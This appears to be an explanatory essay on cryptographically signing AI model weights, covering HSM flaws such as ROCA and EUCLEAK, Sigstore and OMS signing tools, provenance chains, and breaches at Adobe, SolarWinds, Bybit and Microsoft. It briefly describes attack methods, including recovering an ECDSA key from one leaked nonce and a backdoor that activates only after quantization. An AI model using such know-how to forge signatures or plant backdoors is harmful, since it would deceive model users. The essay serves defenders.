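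Here M is the product of many small primes, and only k and a are random. In a toy version with M = 2·3·5·7 = 210, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but a prime of the special form can leave only 12 of them. With the real M, the formula excludes nearly all primes. This structure let the researchers compute the private key from the public key alone. They estimated that a 2,048-bit key would take one processor core at most about 100 years, and an attacker could divide that work among thousands of rented cores. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards with the affected chips.

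ROCA is a troubling precedent for model signing because the attack works from the public key, which the developer has to publish. A key could be vulnerable even if all its protective PKCS #11 attributes were set correctly and it never left the chip. Generating the key with sound software on a laptop and then importing it would have been safer against this particular attack. The chip's primes were real primes and its signatures verified, so a test that checked only for correct output would have missed the flaw.

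Certification can introduce a flaw. FIPS 140 requires modules to test themselves when they start up. In June 2019 Yubico, which makes small security keys, disclosed that on some of its FIPS models the first random values after start-up contained predictable data left over from those tests. This weakened some of the keys and signatures the devices made. The ordinary consumer models were not affected.

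In August 2019, Campana and Bédrune, researchers at the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger, presented the attack that comes closest to a model developer's situation. They bought an HSM from a major vendor and used the vendor's development kit to run their own code on it and watch how it processed PKCS #11 commands. Some malformed commands made it write past the end of a memory buffer. The researchers sent such commands from the connected computer, without logging in, and took control of the device, which let them read out every key and the administrators' credentials. A separate bug in the firmware signature check let them install a backdoor that survived later updates.

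An intruder on a developer's signing server could use the attack these researchers worked out. Marking the key non-exportable would not stop the intruder, because the attack code would run inside the device and could bypass the rules that enforce the mark. The vendor issued a fix. Since the researchers did not name the vendor, outsiders cannot easily match the vulnerable firmware to a particular certificate, so the case is better evidence about HSMs than about FIPS testing.

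EUCLEAK, published by Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab in September 2024, again concerned Infineon chips. This time the problem was in ECDSA, a signature method that many signers use instead of RSA. For each signature the device picks a fresh secret number k, which it uses to compute both parts of the signature, r and s. The second part is

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where h is the digest, d the private key and n a public constant. Anyone who learns k for just one signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

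d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

The time the chip took to compute k⁻¹ depended slightly on k. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe and worked out k from the timing. He had to have the device in hand and open its case, and he used equipment worth about €10,000. The affected products included Yubico's security keys with firmware older than 5.7 and its small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, with firmware older than 2.4. The flaw had been in Infineon's library for 14 years, and the chips passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in that time.

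FIPS 140-3 has an area for leaks of this kind, but NIST had not approved any tests for them when it began validating modules under the standard in 2020. A developer who keeps her HSM in a locked room has less reason to worry about EUCLEAK than about an attack like the Ledger researchers', which works over the HSM's ordinary connection.

The most recent case concerns code that runs before the certified part of a device starts. In 2026 the security company Binarly published flaws in U-Boot, a program that many devices use to load their firmware and check its signature. The flaws were in the code that reads the firmware file and decides which parts the signature covers, and the cryptography was sound. Hurst, who advises Binarly, searched the public FIPS records and found several modules that list U-Boot. In some of them it helps check the firmware, according to Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification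 Ends Where the Code Begins*. The records do not show whether any of the products is vulnerable, because vendors modify U-Boot and give it their own version numbers. HSM owners can seldom find out for themselves, since vendors rarely release the firmware and often encrypt it, but they can ask the vendor whether anyone has analysed the code that shipped.

### What the testing does catch

These cases make certification look less useful than it is, because they became well known only after certification missed the flaws. When a laboratory finds a flaw, the vendor usually fixes it before the product is certified, and the public never hears of it.

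In the programme's early years, NIST surveyed 164 modules and reported that the laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of them, or 49%, and in 88 of 332 algorithm implementations. These rates are high for products that vendors thought were ready for testing. The figures are more than twenty years old, and the rate may be lower now because vendors start with better tools and well-tested libraries. The counts also exclude any flaws the laboratories missed.

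Still, the survey suggests that the tests remove many ordinary mistakes, such as an algorithm that gives wrong results or a key that the device fails to erase. ROCA and EUCLEAK were different. Specialists found them through long study of a single manufacturer's chips, and a laboratory with a fixed list of tests cannot study every product that closely. Despite its criticism, 808bits calls "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers. That seems right for a model developer who also installs patches promptly and does not treat the certificate as a reason to leave the signing server poorly guarded.

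All this testing concerns how the module handles keys and computes signatures. To test signing, a laboratory sends the module made-up messages and checks that the signatures are correct, regardless of what the messages mean. A Level 4 HSM in approved mode would sign the manifest of the fake Privacy Filter repository, which lists loader.py, if someone with valid credentials sent it the digest. The software and people that choose the digest are outside the tested boundary.

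## Tying a signature to one set of model weights

An HSM signs any digest that an authorised user sends it, so other software has to ensure that the digest identifies one particular model. The Sigstore project maintains model-signing, a Python program that does this for OMS. A developer runs it on an ordinary computer, and it contacts the HSM only near the end of the signing process.

### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

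The program first computes a digest of each file in the model's folder, skipping files that belong to git, the version-control system, and any others the developer tells it to ignore. It uses SHA-256 unless the developer picks BLAKE2 or BLAKE3, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. SHA-256 has to process a file from start to end, which is slow for very large files, so the developer can have the program split files into shards, of 1 GB by default, and hash several at once.

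The manifest is a list of file paths and digests. Signing the whole list once is safer than signing each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could combine separately signed files from different releases, such as the weights from one and the tokenizer from another.

The program puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the statement has a subject, which lists the artifacts and their digests, and a predicate, which contains any other claims the signer makes about them. A separate field gives the predicate's type, so software can tell a model signature from, say, a list of components.

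Sigstore's documents differ on where the list of files goes. *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) puts each file's path and digest in the subject. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, by project contributor ralphbean, describes the subject as a single root hash for the whole model. The change log in Sigstore's *Releases* records a new payload format shortly before version 1.0, so the description in *model-signing 1.1.1* is probably out of date. Either layout protects every file, because changing a file changes its digest and therefore the root hash.

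Next, the program wraps the statement in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The signature covers a string that combines the statement with a description of its type. pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, gives Sigstore's definition:

PAE(type, payload) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload

SP is a space, the plus signs join the pieces together, and LEN is a length in bytes. For a statement of 25,000 bytes, the string starts like this:

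DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 25000 {

The type prevents an attacker from presenting a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another. The lengths fix where each part ends, so moving characters from the type into the payload changes the string.

The program hashes this string and gets a signature on the digest. It then saves the envelope and material for checking the signature, such as a certificate, in a separate file called a bundle, usually named model.sig. Because the signature is detached from the model, developers can sign models in any file format without altering them.

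### Using a key in an HSM

Version 1.1.0 of the program added signing through PKCS #11. Version 1.1.1, a bug fix, followed on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest release in May 2026. The developer identifies the key with a URI, a line of text in a standard form:

pkcs11:token=release;object=model-key?module-name=vendor-library&pin-source=file:/secure/pin

This line names the token, the key's label, the HSM vendor's software library and a file containing the PIN. The developer can write the PIN in the line instead, but the PIN may then end up in logs and command histories.

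With version 1.1.1, the key must be on one of three elliptic curves standardised by NIST: P-256, P-384 or P-521. The number in each name is roughly the length of the private key in bits. A developer whose HSM contains only an RSA key must generate an elliptic-curve key. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a newer variant of the same program, had the same restriction in May 2026.

*Model Transparency Go*, a Go version in sampras343's personal repository, is less restrictive about RSA. It lists support for RSA keys of 2,048 to 4,096 bits, as well as P-256 and P-384, but not P-521. The standard build leaves out PKCS #11, so developers who want it have to compile a special version on Linux. The quick-start instructions use SoftHSM2, a program that imitates an HSM in software, so a developer who only follows those instructions will produce valid signatures with a key that no hardware protects.

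### What verification checks

To verify a model, the company supplies the model's folder, the bundle and the public key or identity it expects. The program has no default key or identity.

The program rebuilds the DSSE string and checks the signature on it. If the signature is valid, the program extracts the manifest, hashes the files on the company's disk the same way the developer did, and compares the two lists. In Red Hat's demonstration, an IBM Granite model passed this check. After the demonstrator deleted config.json from the folder, the program reported a signature mismatch.

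Extra files also cause a mismatch by default, which helps against attacks like the fake Privacy Filter. If an attacker added loader.py to a properly signed model, the company would find out. But version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore files that aren't listed in the manifest, and with that option on, loader.py would go unnoticed. One of the Go version's example commands turns it on.

The list of ignored files also needs checking, because an attacker could put code in an ignored folder without breaking the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which paths the developer chose to leave out, and the verifier can skip them automatically.

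The verifier can also fail. Before version 1.0.1, a bug in the command-line program made it report success when verification had failed. A company that had automated the check would have accepted altered models.

### A trillion parameters in 32 bytes

Consider a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Its weights take up 2 TB. *Sentry*, a research system for checking models and datasets, provides a speed for the calculation: an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash a model of 8,623 MB, or about 332 MB per second. At that speed, the 2 TB would take

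2,000,000 MB ÷ 332 MB per second ≈ 6,000 seconds,

or 100 minutes. This is a pessimistic figure, because it comes from the slowest of several hash functions and a single sequential pass. Hashing 16 shards at once would take a little over six minutes, provided the disks could deliver 5.3 GB per second.

The manifest is tiny by comparison. Sentry's signed payload for a model with 932 layers is 294,732 bytes, or about 316 bytes per layer. Sentry's digests are twice as long as SHA-256 digests, so an entry with SHA-256 should take about 250 bytes. Red Hat says Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB, which would mean 100 files here.

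| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB |
| Manifest with one entry per 20 GB file | 25 kB |
| Manifest with one entry per 1 GB shard | 500 kB |
| SHA-256 digest sent to the HSM | 32 bytes |
| P-256 signature returned by the HSM | 64 bytes |

The signature consists of the two numbers r and s from the ECDSA method, 32 bytes each. (The usual file encoding adds a few more bytes.)

The HSM never processes the weights, so what the signature proves depends on the computer that hashed them. An intruder who controls that computer can replace a weight file before the program reads it, or change a digest in the manifest, without stealing the key or attacking the HSM. The HSM still signs normally, and verification will succeed for every user who checks the intruder's model.

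Sending all 2 TB to the HSM for hashing would not help much. The digest would match the bytes the HSM received, but the HSM could not verify that they came from the training run.

Some newer tools move the hashing even further from the signer. Many companies store models in registries built for software containers, which keep their own list of files and digests. The Go version can sign such a list without having the model's files on disk. This avoids a long download, but the developer then vouches for digests that the registry supplied.

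A better safeguard is to have a second computer, under a different administrator, hash the model independently. The person who approves the signature can then check that the two digests match. The second computer could use the securesign variant's command for computing a model's digest without signing it. An intruder would have to control both computers, or alter the weights before either computer read the files.

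CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could tamper with it before publication. It also recommends a second signature at publication. Signing during training shortens the period of risk but cannot eliminate it, since an intruder in the training system could change the weights before the first signature.

### Hashing on the GPU

The same delay affects users. CoSAI wants them to verify a model immediately before loading it, but a company that often restarts a 2 TB model may not want to wait even six minutes each time. If it verifies only once, after the download, it will miss later changes to the weights on its own disks.

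Sentry, designed by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi at Purdue University, hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. Ordinary SHA-256 cannot make good use of a GPU, because each step needs the result of the previous one, so Sentry uses a Merkle tree. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads each hash a block. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until one digest remains. A model of 8,623 MB requires about a million blocks and 20 rounds of pairing.

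The layers of a model are usually scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing would double the memory the model needs. Sentry's best method leaves them in place and uses a table of addresses to find them. This took 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested.

With this method, Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU running Sigstore's approach. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hash function that CPUs handle slowly. With SHA-256, Sentry was at most about 30 times as fast on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. The comparison probably overstates Sentry's advantage, because the baseline hashed each model sequentially on a machine with 64 CPU cores, and sharding would have used more of them. The largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters, so the results provide little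 direct evidence about models spread over many GPUs.

Sentry can also check training data. Training programs shuffle their data, so Sentry uses a "lattice hash" that does not depend on order. It hashes each item separately and adds up the digests, starting again from zero whenever the total reaches a fixed limit. With a limit of 16, for example, digests of 5, 9 and 4 add up to 18, which becomes 2. Sentry keeps a running total for each data provider and compares it with the total that the provider signed.

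When signing, however, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory and computes the signature there. A non-exportable key in an HSM cannot be copied this way, so a developer who signs with Sentry as designed has to give up hardware custody of the key. An intruder who can read the GPU's memory while the key is there can steal it.

Putting the signing key on the GPU saves little time. Signing a single digest there took about 9 milliseconds, which is trivial compared with the time it takes to hash a large model. A developer could hash on the GPU and send the final 32 bytes to an HSM, which would keep the key in the device and preserve nearly all of the speed. Sentry relies on Sigstore, whose short-lived certificates would limit the damage from a stolen key. Users who only verify with Sentry don't need a signing key on the GPU.

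Sentry's digest also differs from the one OMS uses, even for the same model. It covers the numbers in memory but not the tokenizer or configuration files, so an attacker could edit the table of labels in Privacy Filter's config.json without changing the digest.

### What counts as the same model

A digest identifies exact bytes, but people usually mean something looser by "the same model". They rarely run a large model exactly as its developer released it. They may quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight, the 2 TB model shrinks to about 500 GB. They may also fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), merge an adapter (a small set of trained adjustments) into its weights, or convert its files for different software.

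Each of these changes produces a new digest, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The verification program reports the same mismatch for a harmless conversion as for a hidden backdoor.

Hashing the numbers in the weights, instead of the file that contains them, would help in some cases. Sigstore mentions this as a possible future feature, though mainly to speed up hashing.

| Change | Effect on the weights | Would a digest of the numbers still match? |
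|---|---|---|
| Converting the file format | The same numbers, arranged differently | Yes, if the conversion alters no values and everyone hashes them in an agreed order |
| Quantizing | Nearly every number is rounded | No |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all numbers change | Only for layers that stayed frozen |
| Merging an adapter | Numbers in the adapted layers change | Only for the other layers |

Sentry can produce a digest for each layer, which would let an auditor confirm that fine-tuning had not changed certain layers. Unchanged layers do not establish that the model behaves similarly, since a change to one layer can affect everything the model does.

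An adapter that the user keeps as a separate file is easy to overlook. The original weights still match the developer's signature, but the model that runs combines them with the adapter, so the company needs a signature on both.

### Signed links from parent to child

Under the usual proposal, whoever changes a model signs the result and names the original. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a developer signs each model as an isolated set of files. At the second, signatures form a chain, so that a quantized model points to the model it came from, which may point to an earlier one. At the third, the signer adds structured information about how they made the model, and companies use software to accept or reject models by their own rules.

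OMS currently provides the first level. CoSAI expects the program to support signed provenance in future releases, and Maruseac and colleagues planned to add details such as training data and hardware to the signature format. Some contributors prefer to keep these claims separate. *OMS model signature and other attestations* (ralphbean) proposes that the model signature cover only the model, and that each further claim have its own signature and refer to the model by its root hash. A company's testing team could then add its results years later without invalidating the developer's signature.

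That arrangement seems more practical for a model that passes through many hands, but it lets anyone who redistributes the model quietly drop an unfavourable test result. ralphbean suggests that users insist on particular statements from particular signers. Users would then notice a missing test result if they knew to ask for it, but they could still miss a warning they had never heard of.

A chain also breaks if one participant does not sign. CoSAI acknowledges that companies will often have to accept models whose earlier history is incomplete.

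Even a complete chain consists of its signers' claims. Someone could sign a model of unknown origin and name a respected model as its parent. The parent's digest would be correct, since anyone can compute it, and the parent's developer would not have to approve the claim.

In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) tries to make the link easier to check for quantized models. The person who quantizes a model signs a record containing the method, digests of the original weights, the quantized weights and the software used, and a measure of how much the weights in each layer changed.

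As a small example, suppose that a layer has four weights and the quantized format allows only multiples of 0.125:

| Original | Quantized | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| −0.47 | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The largest error is 0.05, and the mean squared error is about 0.001. Sharif recommends setting limits for each quantization method and rejecting models that exceed them. A quantized file made from a different model would fail such a test by a wide margin.

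The test has two weaknesses. A user who has only the quantized file cannot measure the errors and must trust the signed figures. More seriously, an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it. If the attacker has built the bad behaviour into the rounding, even an honest quantization will trigger it, with errors that look normal. Sharif lists this attack among the threats and cites research in which it succeeded 88.7% of the time.

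The digest of the software may be more useful than the error limits. Quantization is often deterministic, so someone with the original weights and the same program can repeat it and check whether the digests match. A match would confirm the link between parent and child without requiring trust in the signer. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder because it needs the training data and the results can vary slightly between machines.

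The Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed Sharif's draft, which is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

### Who signs and who checks

Publishers have taken up signing faster than users have taken up checking signatures. NVIDIA was already signing its catalogue when OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of the signing program in April 2025, and IBM and OpenAI have also signed models. In late 2025, Hugging Face had no feature for signing the models it hosts, although the OMS project hoped to work with it on one.

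NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, later than CoSAI recommends, so its signature does not rule out tampering between training and publication. Its catalogue also contains models that other companies trained, including a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but a user needs a digest or signature from Meta to check whether they match what Meta released.

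No public figures seem to exist on how many users verify signatures, but NVIDIA's procedure takes enough manual work that many probably do not. NVIDIA's NIM, which packages models with the software to run them, automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but users have to check the signature separately. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user installs two tools, finds a 64-character identifier for the model's configuration, and uses it to look up the right version in NVIDIA's catalogue. The user then downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the verification command.

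The certificate comes from the same NVIDIA catalogue service as the model and signature. An attacker who took over that service could supply a false model and a false certificate to match, so a careful user would get the certificate once and keep it to check later downloads.

OpenSSF recommends checking a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when a company chooses it for use, and when a developer builds another model from it. Few people will do this by hand every time. ralphbean suggests that the server running the model check for the required signatures before loading it and refuse any model that lacks them. The company then decides once whose signatures to accept, and the check runs even if an engineer forgets about it.

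## Who can make the key sign

A server that rejects unsigned models will still load any model signed with the right key. An attacker who wants it to load his own model can either copy the key or get the hardware security module (HSM) that holds the key to sign the model. HSMs are good at preventing copying, but they do much less to stop an intruder from using the key through a computer that is logged in to the HSM.

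### Keys that attackers copied

In 2022 the group LAPSUS$ leaked files it had stolen from the chip maker NVIDIA, including two code-signing certificates. Malware signed with them appeared within days, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Certificates are public, so the leak must also have contained the private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explains that Windows still accepted them for drivers, the programs that control hardware.

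NVIDIA evidently kept these keys in files. If it had kept them only in an HSM, as non-exportable keys, LAPSUS$ might still have obtained some signatures while inside the network. But the group could not have published the keys, so strangers who downloaded the leak could not have signed anything with them.

The theft of a Microsoft key is harder to judge. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft places in China, used the key to forge tokens, which are signed messages that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts among the victims. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced these keys by hand, and stopped doing so that year after a major cloud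 outage linked to the process. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open government mailboxes as well.

Microsoft has not established how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Six months later it added a correction to its report, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. It still thinks the key left the signing environment through operational errors.

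Schneier (2023), in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese*, wrote that the key should have stayed in an HSM. That would have ruled out a leak through the crash dump, because the key would never have been in a server's memory. It might not have ruled out every other explanation, such as an insider copying the key when it was created, which was one of the 46 hypotheses Microsoft investigated. The Board recommends HSMs where they are feasible, but accepts that they may not be viable for some very large systems. A model developer might sign only a few releases a month, so that exception does not apply to it. Microsoft now generates, stores and replaces its token-signing keys in a managed HSM service, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

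### Signatures that attackers got without the key

In 2012, intruders used Adobe's signing service to sign two malicious utilities, even though Adobe kept its code-signing keys in HSMs. Esler (2012), in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, quotes the company's account. The intruders started on another Adobe machine and moved to a build server, which turns source code into finished programs. From there they requested the signatures through the same protocol used for genuine software. The server had no other rights over the signing system, but being able to request signatures was enough. Adobe confirmed that the private key never left the HSM, and a spokeswoman told iTnews, in *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*, that the devices were in physically secure facilities.

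The HSM did limit the damage. The intruders could no longer sign anything once Adobe shut down its signing system, whereas anyone with a copy of NVIDIA's keys could keep signing.

Since 2023, the certificate industry has required code-signing keys to be kept in certified hardware. The rule forbids keeping them elsewhere, as NVIDIA apparently did, but it would not have prevented Adobe's case, because Adobe was already using hardware in 2012. The rule is still an encouraging precedent for AI because the industry imposed it through the authorities that issue certificates, without a new law. Model signing has no equivalent so far. The OMS tools accept self-signed certificates, which a developer can make without an authority asking where the key is kept.

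The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, got their backdoor signed without requesting a signature. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program of that name that they left on a build server. Every second, it checked whether the server was compiling SolarWinds' Orion product. When it was, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It also checked that the file was the version it expected, since a failed build might have led the developers to investigate. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020) notes that the signature helped the backdoor run with high privileges and escape attention.

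No form of key custody would have prevented this, because authorized people unknowingly signed the wrong file. Comparing it with a second build from a separate, clean machine might have exposed the problem. Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large training run as a similar check, so an intruder who alters the weights before anyone hashes them is harder to catch.

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion after its signers approved a transaction they could not read. Bybit required at least three people to approve a transfer from its main reserve. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the attackers had used a Safe developer's computer to alter the code of Safe{Wallet}, the website where the signers approved transfers. The page showed a routine transfer. When a signer clicked to approve it,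 the code substituted a different transaction, had the signer's wallet sign that one, and then restored the original details.

The substitute changed a field called "operation" from 0 to 1, which made the reserve's software run code from an address the attackers had chosen. A function in that code, misleadingly named "transfer", replaced the program that controlled the reserve with the attackers' own.

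Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK, a blockchain security firm, he said afterwards that he had not checked the transaction on the screen of his hardware wallet, a small device that keeps a signing key much as an HSM does. Checking might not have helped, because such devices don't show the full meaning of what the user is signing, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out, and Bybit had previously made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type.

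Someone who approves a model release through an HSM has even less information to check, because a 32-byte digest has no "operation" field. The approver can only compare its 64 hexadecimal characters with another copy, so the check is only as reliable as the source of that copy. If both copies come from the same compromised server, they will match.

### Restricting what an intruder can get signed

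PKCS #11 has an attribute, CKA_ALWAYS_AUTHENTICATE, that requires the PIN before every signature. Without it, a program that has logged in can keep signing until it logs out. The attribute stops an intruder who takes over a session from signing unless he knows the PIN. It achieves little if the signing program reads the PIN from a file on the server, because the intruder can read the file too. A keypad connected directly to the HSM is better, since the PIN never passes through the server. Even then, the intruder can wait for a genuine release and substitute the digest of his own model. If the officer enters the PIN, sees an error message, assumes a glitch and enters it again, the HSM signs both models.

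Requiring several officers to approve makes it harder for one dishonest or careless person to misuse the key. Many HSMs can require approval from m of n officers. If the rule is three of five, for example, the developer can lose two officers' cards and still use the key. Several states could use a similar arrangement to approve a training run jointly. The developer should check what the officers are approving, because on some devices they unlock the key once and the server can then sign any number of times until someone locks it again.

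Adding officers also helps less if they all rely on the same information. Suppose each officer would miss a substituted digest one time in ten. Three officers checking independently would all miss it one time in a thousand, but if they all look at the same falsified screen, as happened at Bybit, the second and third add almost no protection. The officers should therefore use different computers and get the expected digest by different routes.

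A separate signing service can check requests before they reach the HSM. Adobe had such a service, but it accepted the malicious utilities because they came from an approved server. A stricter service would require the whole manifest and compute the final digest itself. It could then refuse a manifest that lists an unexpected program such as loader.py, or one whose digests differ from those a second computer recorded. Rivas and colleagues suggest a similar service for Bybit that would have checked each transaction against fixed policies.

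These checks can catch a wrong file, but they can't confirm that the model behaves as intended, because a manifest doesn't show how the weights behave. Google warns that even inspecting the model is not enough to determine whether someone has injected bad behaviour. The service also needs its own access to the HSM, which makes it the obvious target for an attacker. Its machine should run little else, and its administrators should not also run the training systems.

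Rate limits suit model developers better than most signers because developers release models so rarely. A limit of one signature a day would cause them little inconvenience and would stop an intruder from signing hundreds of files in an hour, but the intruder may need only one signature. The timestamps in Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) show that intruders at Adobe signed one file on the evening of 25 July and two the next evening. A limit high enough for a busy software company would not have stopped them.

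The developer can find misuse afterwards by comparing the HSM's audit log with her list of releases. A signature in the log with no matching release suggests that someone misused the key inside the HSM. If a valid signature appears in public but not in the log, someone has probably copied the key. She should send each log entry to another machine as it is written, so that an intruder on the signing server cannot delete the entries for his signatures.

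Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how its key leaked. The Cyber Safety Review Board advises cloud companies to log all access to private keys and keep the logs until at least two years after a key expires, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable kinds. A model developer could do the same at almost no cost, since its HSM would produce few log entries.

Threshold signatures go further than officer approval because no single device has the whole key. RSA shows the idea with the small numbers used earlier, n = 33 and d = 7. Split d into 3 and 4 and give each part to a different device. To sign a digest of 4, each device computes its share:

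4^3 mod 33 = 31

4^4 mod 33 = 25

Their product is 775, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. That is the same signature that the full key would produce, so users verify it in the ordinary way. (With real keys the parts are random and very large, and other schemes let any m of n devices sign.)

If the key is split between two devices, an attacker must break into both to copy it. If the devices come from different manufacturers, a flaw like ROCA in one manufacturer's products won't necessarily expose the key. But ordinary PKCS #11 commands do not coordinate the devices, so the developer needs extra software. ECDSA is harder to split than RSA because its formula requires the inverse of a secret number that neither device is allowed to hold in full. If both devices accept digests from the same server, an attacker who breaks into that server can still get a signature.

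### Sigstore's alternative

Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with the short-lived certificates described earlier. Its own certificate authority ties each certificate to a login. The signing program makes a new key pair for each signature, then discards the private key. An automated workflow can log in and sign on the developer's behalf. Users can still verify the signature years later because Sigstore's transparency log, a public record of signatures, shows that the developer made it while the certificate was valid.

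The log is a Merkle tree, like the one Sentry builds from a model's weights, so a single root digest covers every entry. Proving that one entry is among a billion takes only about 30 digests, or 960 bytes, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. Outsiders can save old root digests and check new ones against them to confirm that the operator has only added entries. The check would fail if the operator had removed or changed an earlier entry.

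This design would have prevented both thefts described above, at least in the form they took, because a company that signs with Sigstore has no old key files to leak and no seven-year-old key that someone forgot to retire.

Attackers now target the login instead. In May 2026 they inserted code into the release workflow of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and read the workflow's login token from the machine's memory. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software is built, counts 84 malicious packages released with valid Sigstore certificates that named the correct repository and workflow.

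Two similar attacks soon followed. In June someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages with valid build records, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. In July attackers exploited a badly configured workflow at AsyncAPI, another software project. They obtained a bot's access token and used it to add code to branches that the project publishes automatically (Microsoft, 2026). The project's real release workflow then built and signed the malicious packages. This kind of publishing is vulnerable because the workflow's identity becomes the credential, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*.

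These attacks do not show that an HSM is safer. If the same workflows had been allowed to request signatures from an HSM, the attackers could have obtained signatures through them, just as Adobe's intruders did through the build server. Requiring a person to approve each release matters more than where the key is kept. An HSM with several officers makes that approval easy to enforce, but a Sigstore user can also require a named person to log in with a hardware token.

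Sigstore's certificates expire quickly, which should limit what a thief can do with a stolen login token. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that removed this limit, so that one stolen token gave permanent signing access. Sigstore users therefore depend on its code being correct, as HSM owners depend on the vendor's firmware.

Sigstore's clearest advantage is in detecting misuse. Microsoft learned of the forged tokens from a customer, the State Department, which had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. With Sigstore, a developer can have a program watch the log for any signature in her name. An attacker cannot skip the log, because the user's software expects proof that the signature is in it. A rogue insider can still release a model as if the company had signed it, contrary to the Sigstore project's claim, but the company can find out. Someone still has to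 compare the log entries with the planned releases, because malicious signatures can carry the same identity as genuine ones, as they did in the TanStack attack.

Sigstore's public log is a drawback for a developer with unreleased models. Each entry shows who signed and when, although the digest does not reveal the weights. If a company signed every checkpoint this way, competitors could follow the pace of its training. The entry is permanent, and an e-mail address like the one on Privacy Filter's certificate may tell attackers which employee to target. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders cannot watch the log for misuse.

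A developer who uses the public service also needs the login provider, the certificate authority and the log to be working when she signs. An HSM can sign without an internet connection, so it is more suitable for weights kept on an isolated network. It is also more suitable for a company that does not want an outside organisation to be able to issue certificates in its name.

Sigstore also has long-lived keys, because users' software has to start from a key it already trusts. Five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust in 2021 (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). Anyone who stole enough of the root keys could set up a false certificate authority and impersonate every developer who relies on the service. The root keys therefore need at least as much protection as a developer's own. Sigstore moves the work of protecting keys to a few specialists, which is probably an improvement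 for most developers.

For a company that releases a few valuable models a year, I would choose an HSM key with several independent approvers and publish each signature in a transparency log when the model comes out. This gives up Sigstore's convenience but keeps most of its advantage in detecting misuse. A small team that publishes models from an automated workflow would be better off with Sigstore than with an HSM it has no time to maintain.

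### Withdrawing a key without voiding old signatures

When someone else may have gained control of a key, its owner asks the certification authority to revoke the certificate. The authority adds the certificate to a public list, and software that checks the list stops accepting it. Without a further step, that software would also reject every legitimate signature made with the key.

Trusted timestamps allow a more selective approach. Right after signing, the developer sends a digest of the signature to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the combination with its own key and returns it. Someone who steals the developer's key and backdates a signature cannot get an honest authority to confirm the false date.

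Adobe used this in 2012. On 4 October it revoked its certificate for all code signed after 10 July, which was 15 days before the earliest malicious signature it had found. With that cut-off, the rule gives these results:

| What someone signed | Time on the independent timestamp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine program, in May | May | Accept |
| A malicious utility, on 25 July | 25 July | Reject |
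| Malware, in August, with the computer's clock set to May | August | Reject |
| A genuine program, in August | August | Reject until Adobe signs it again |
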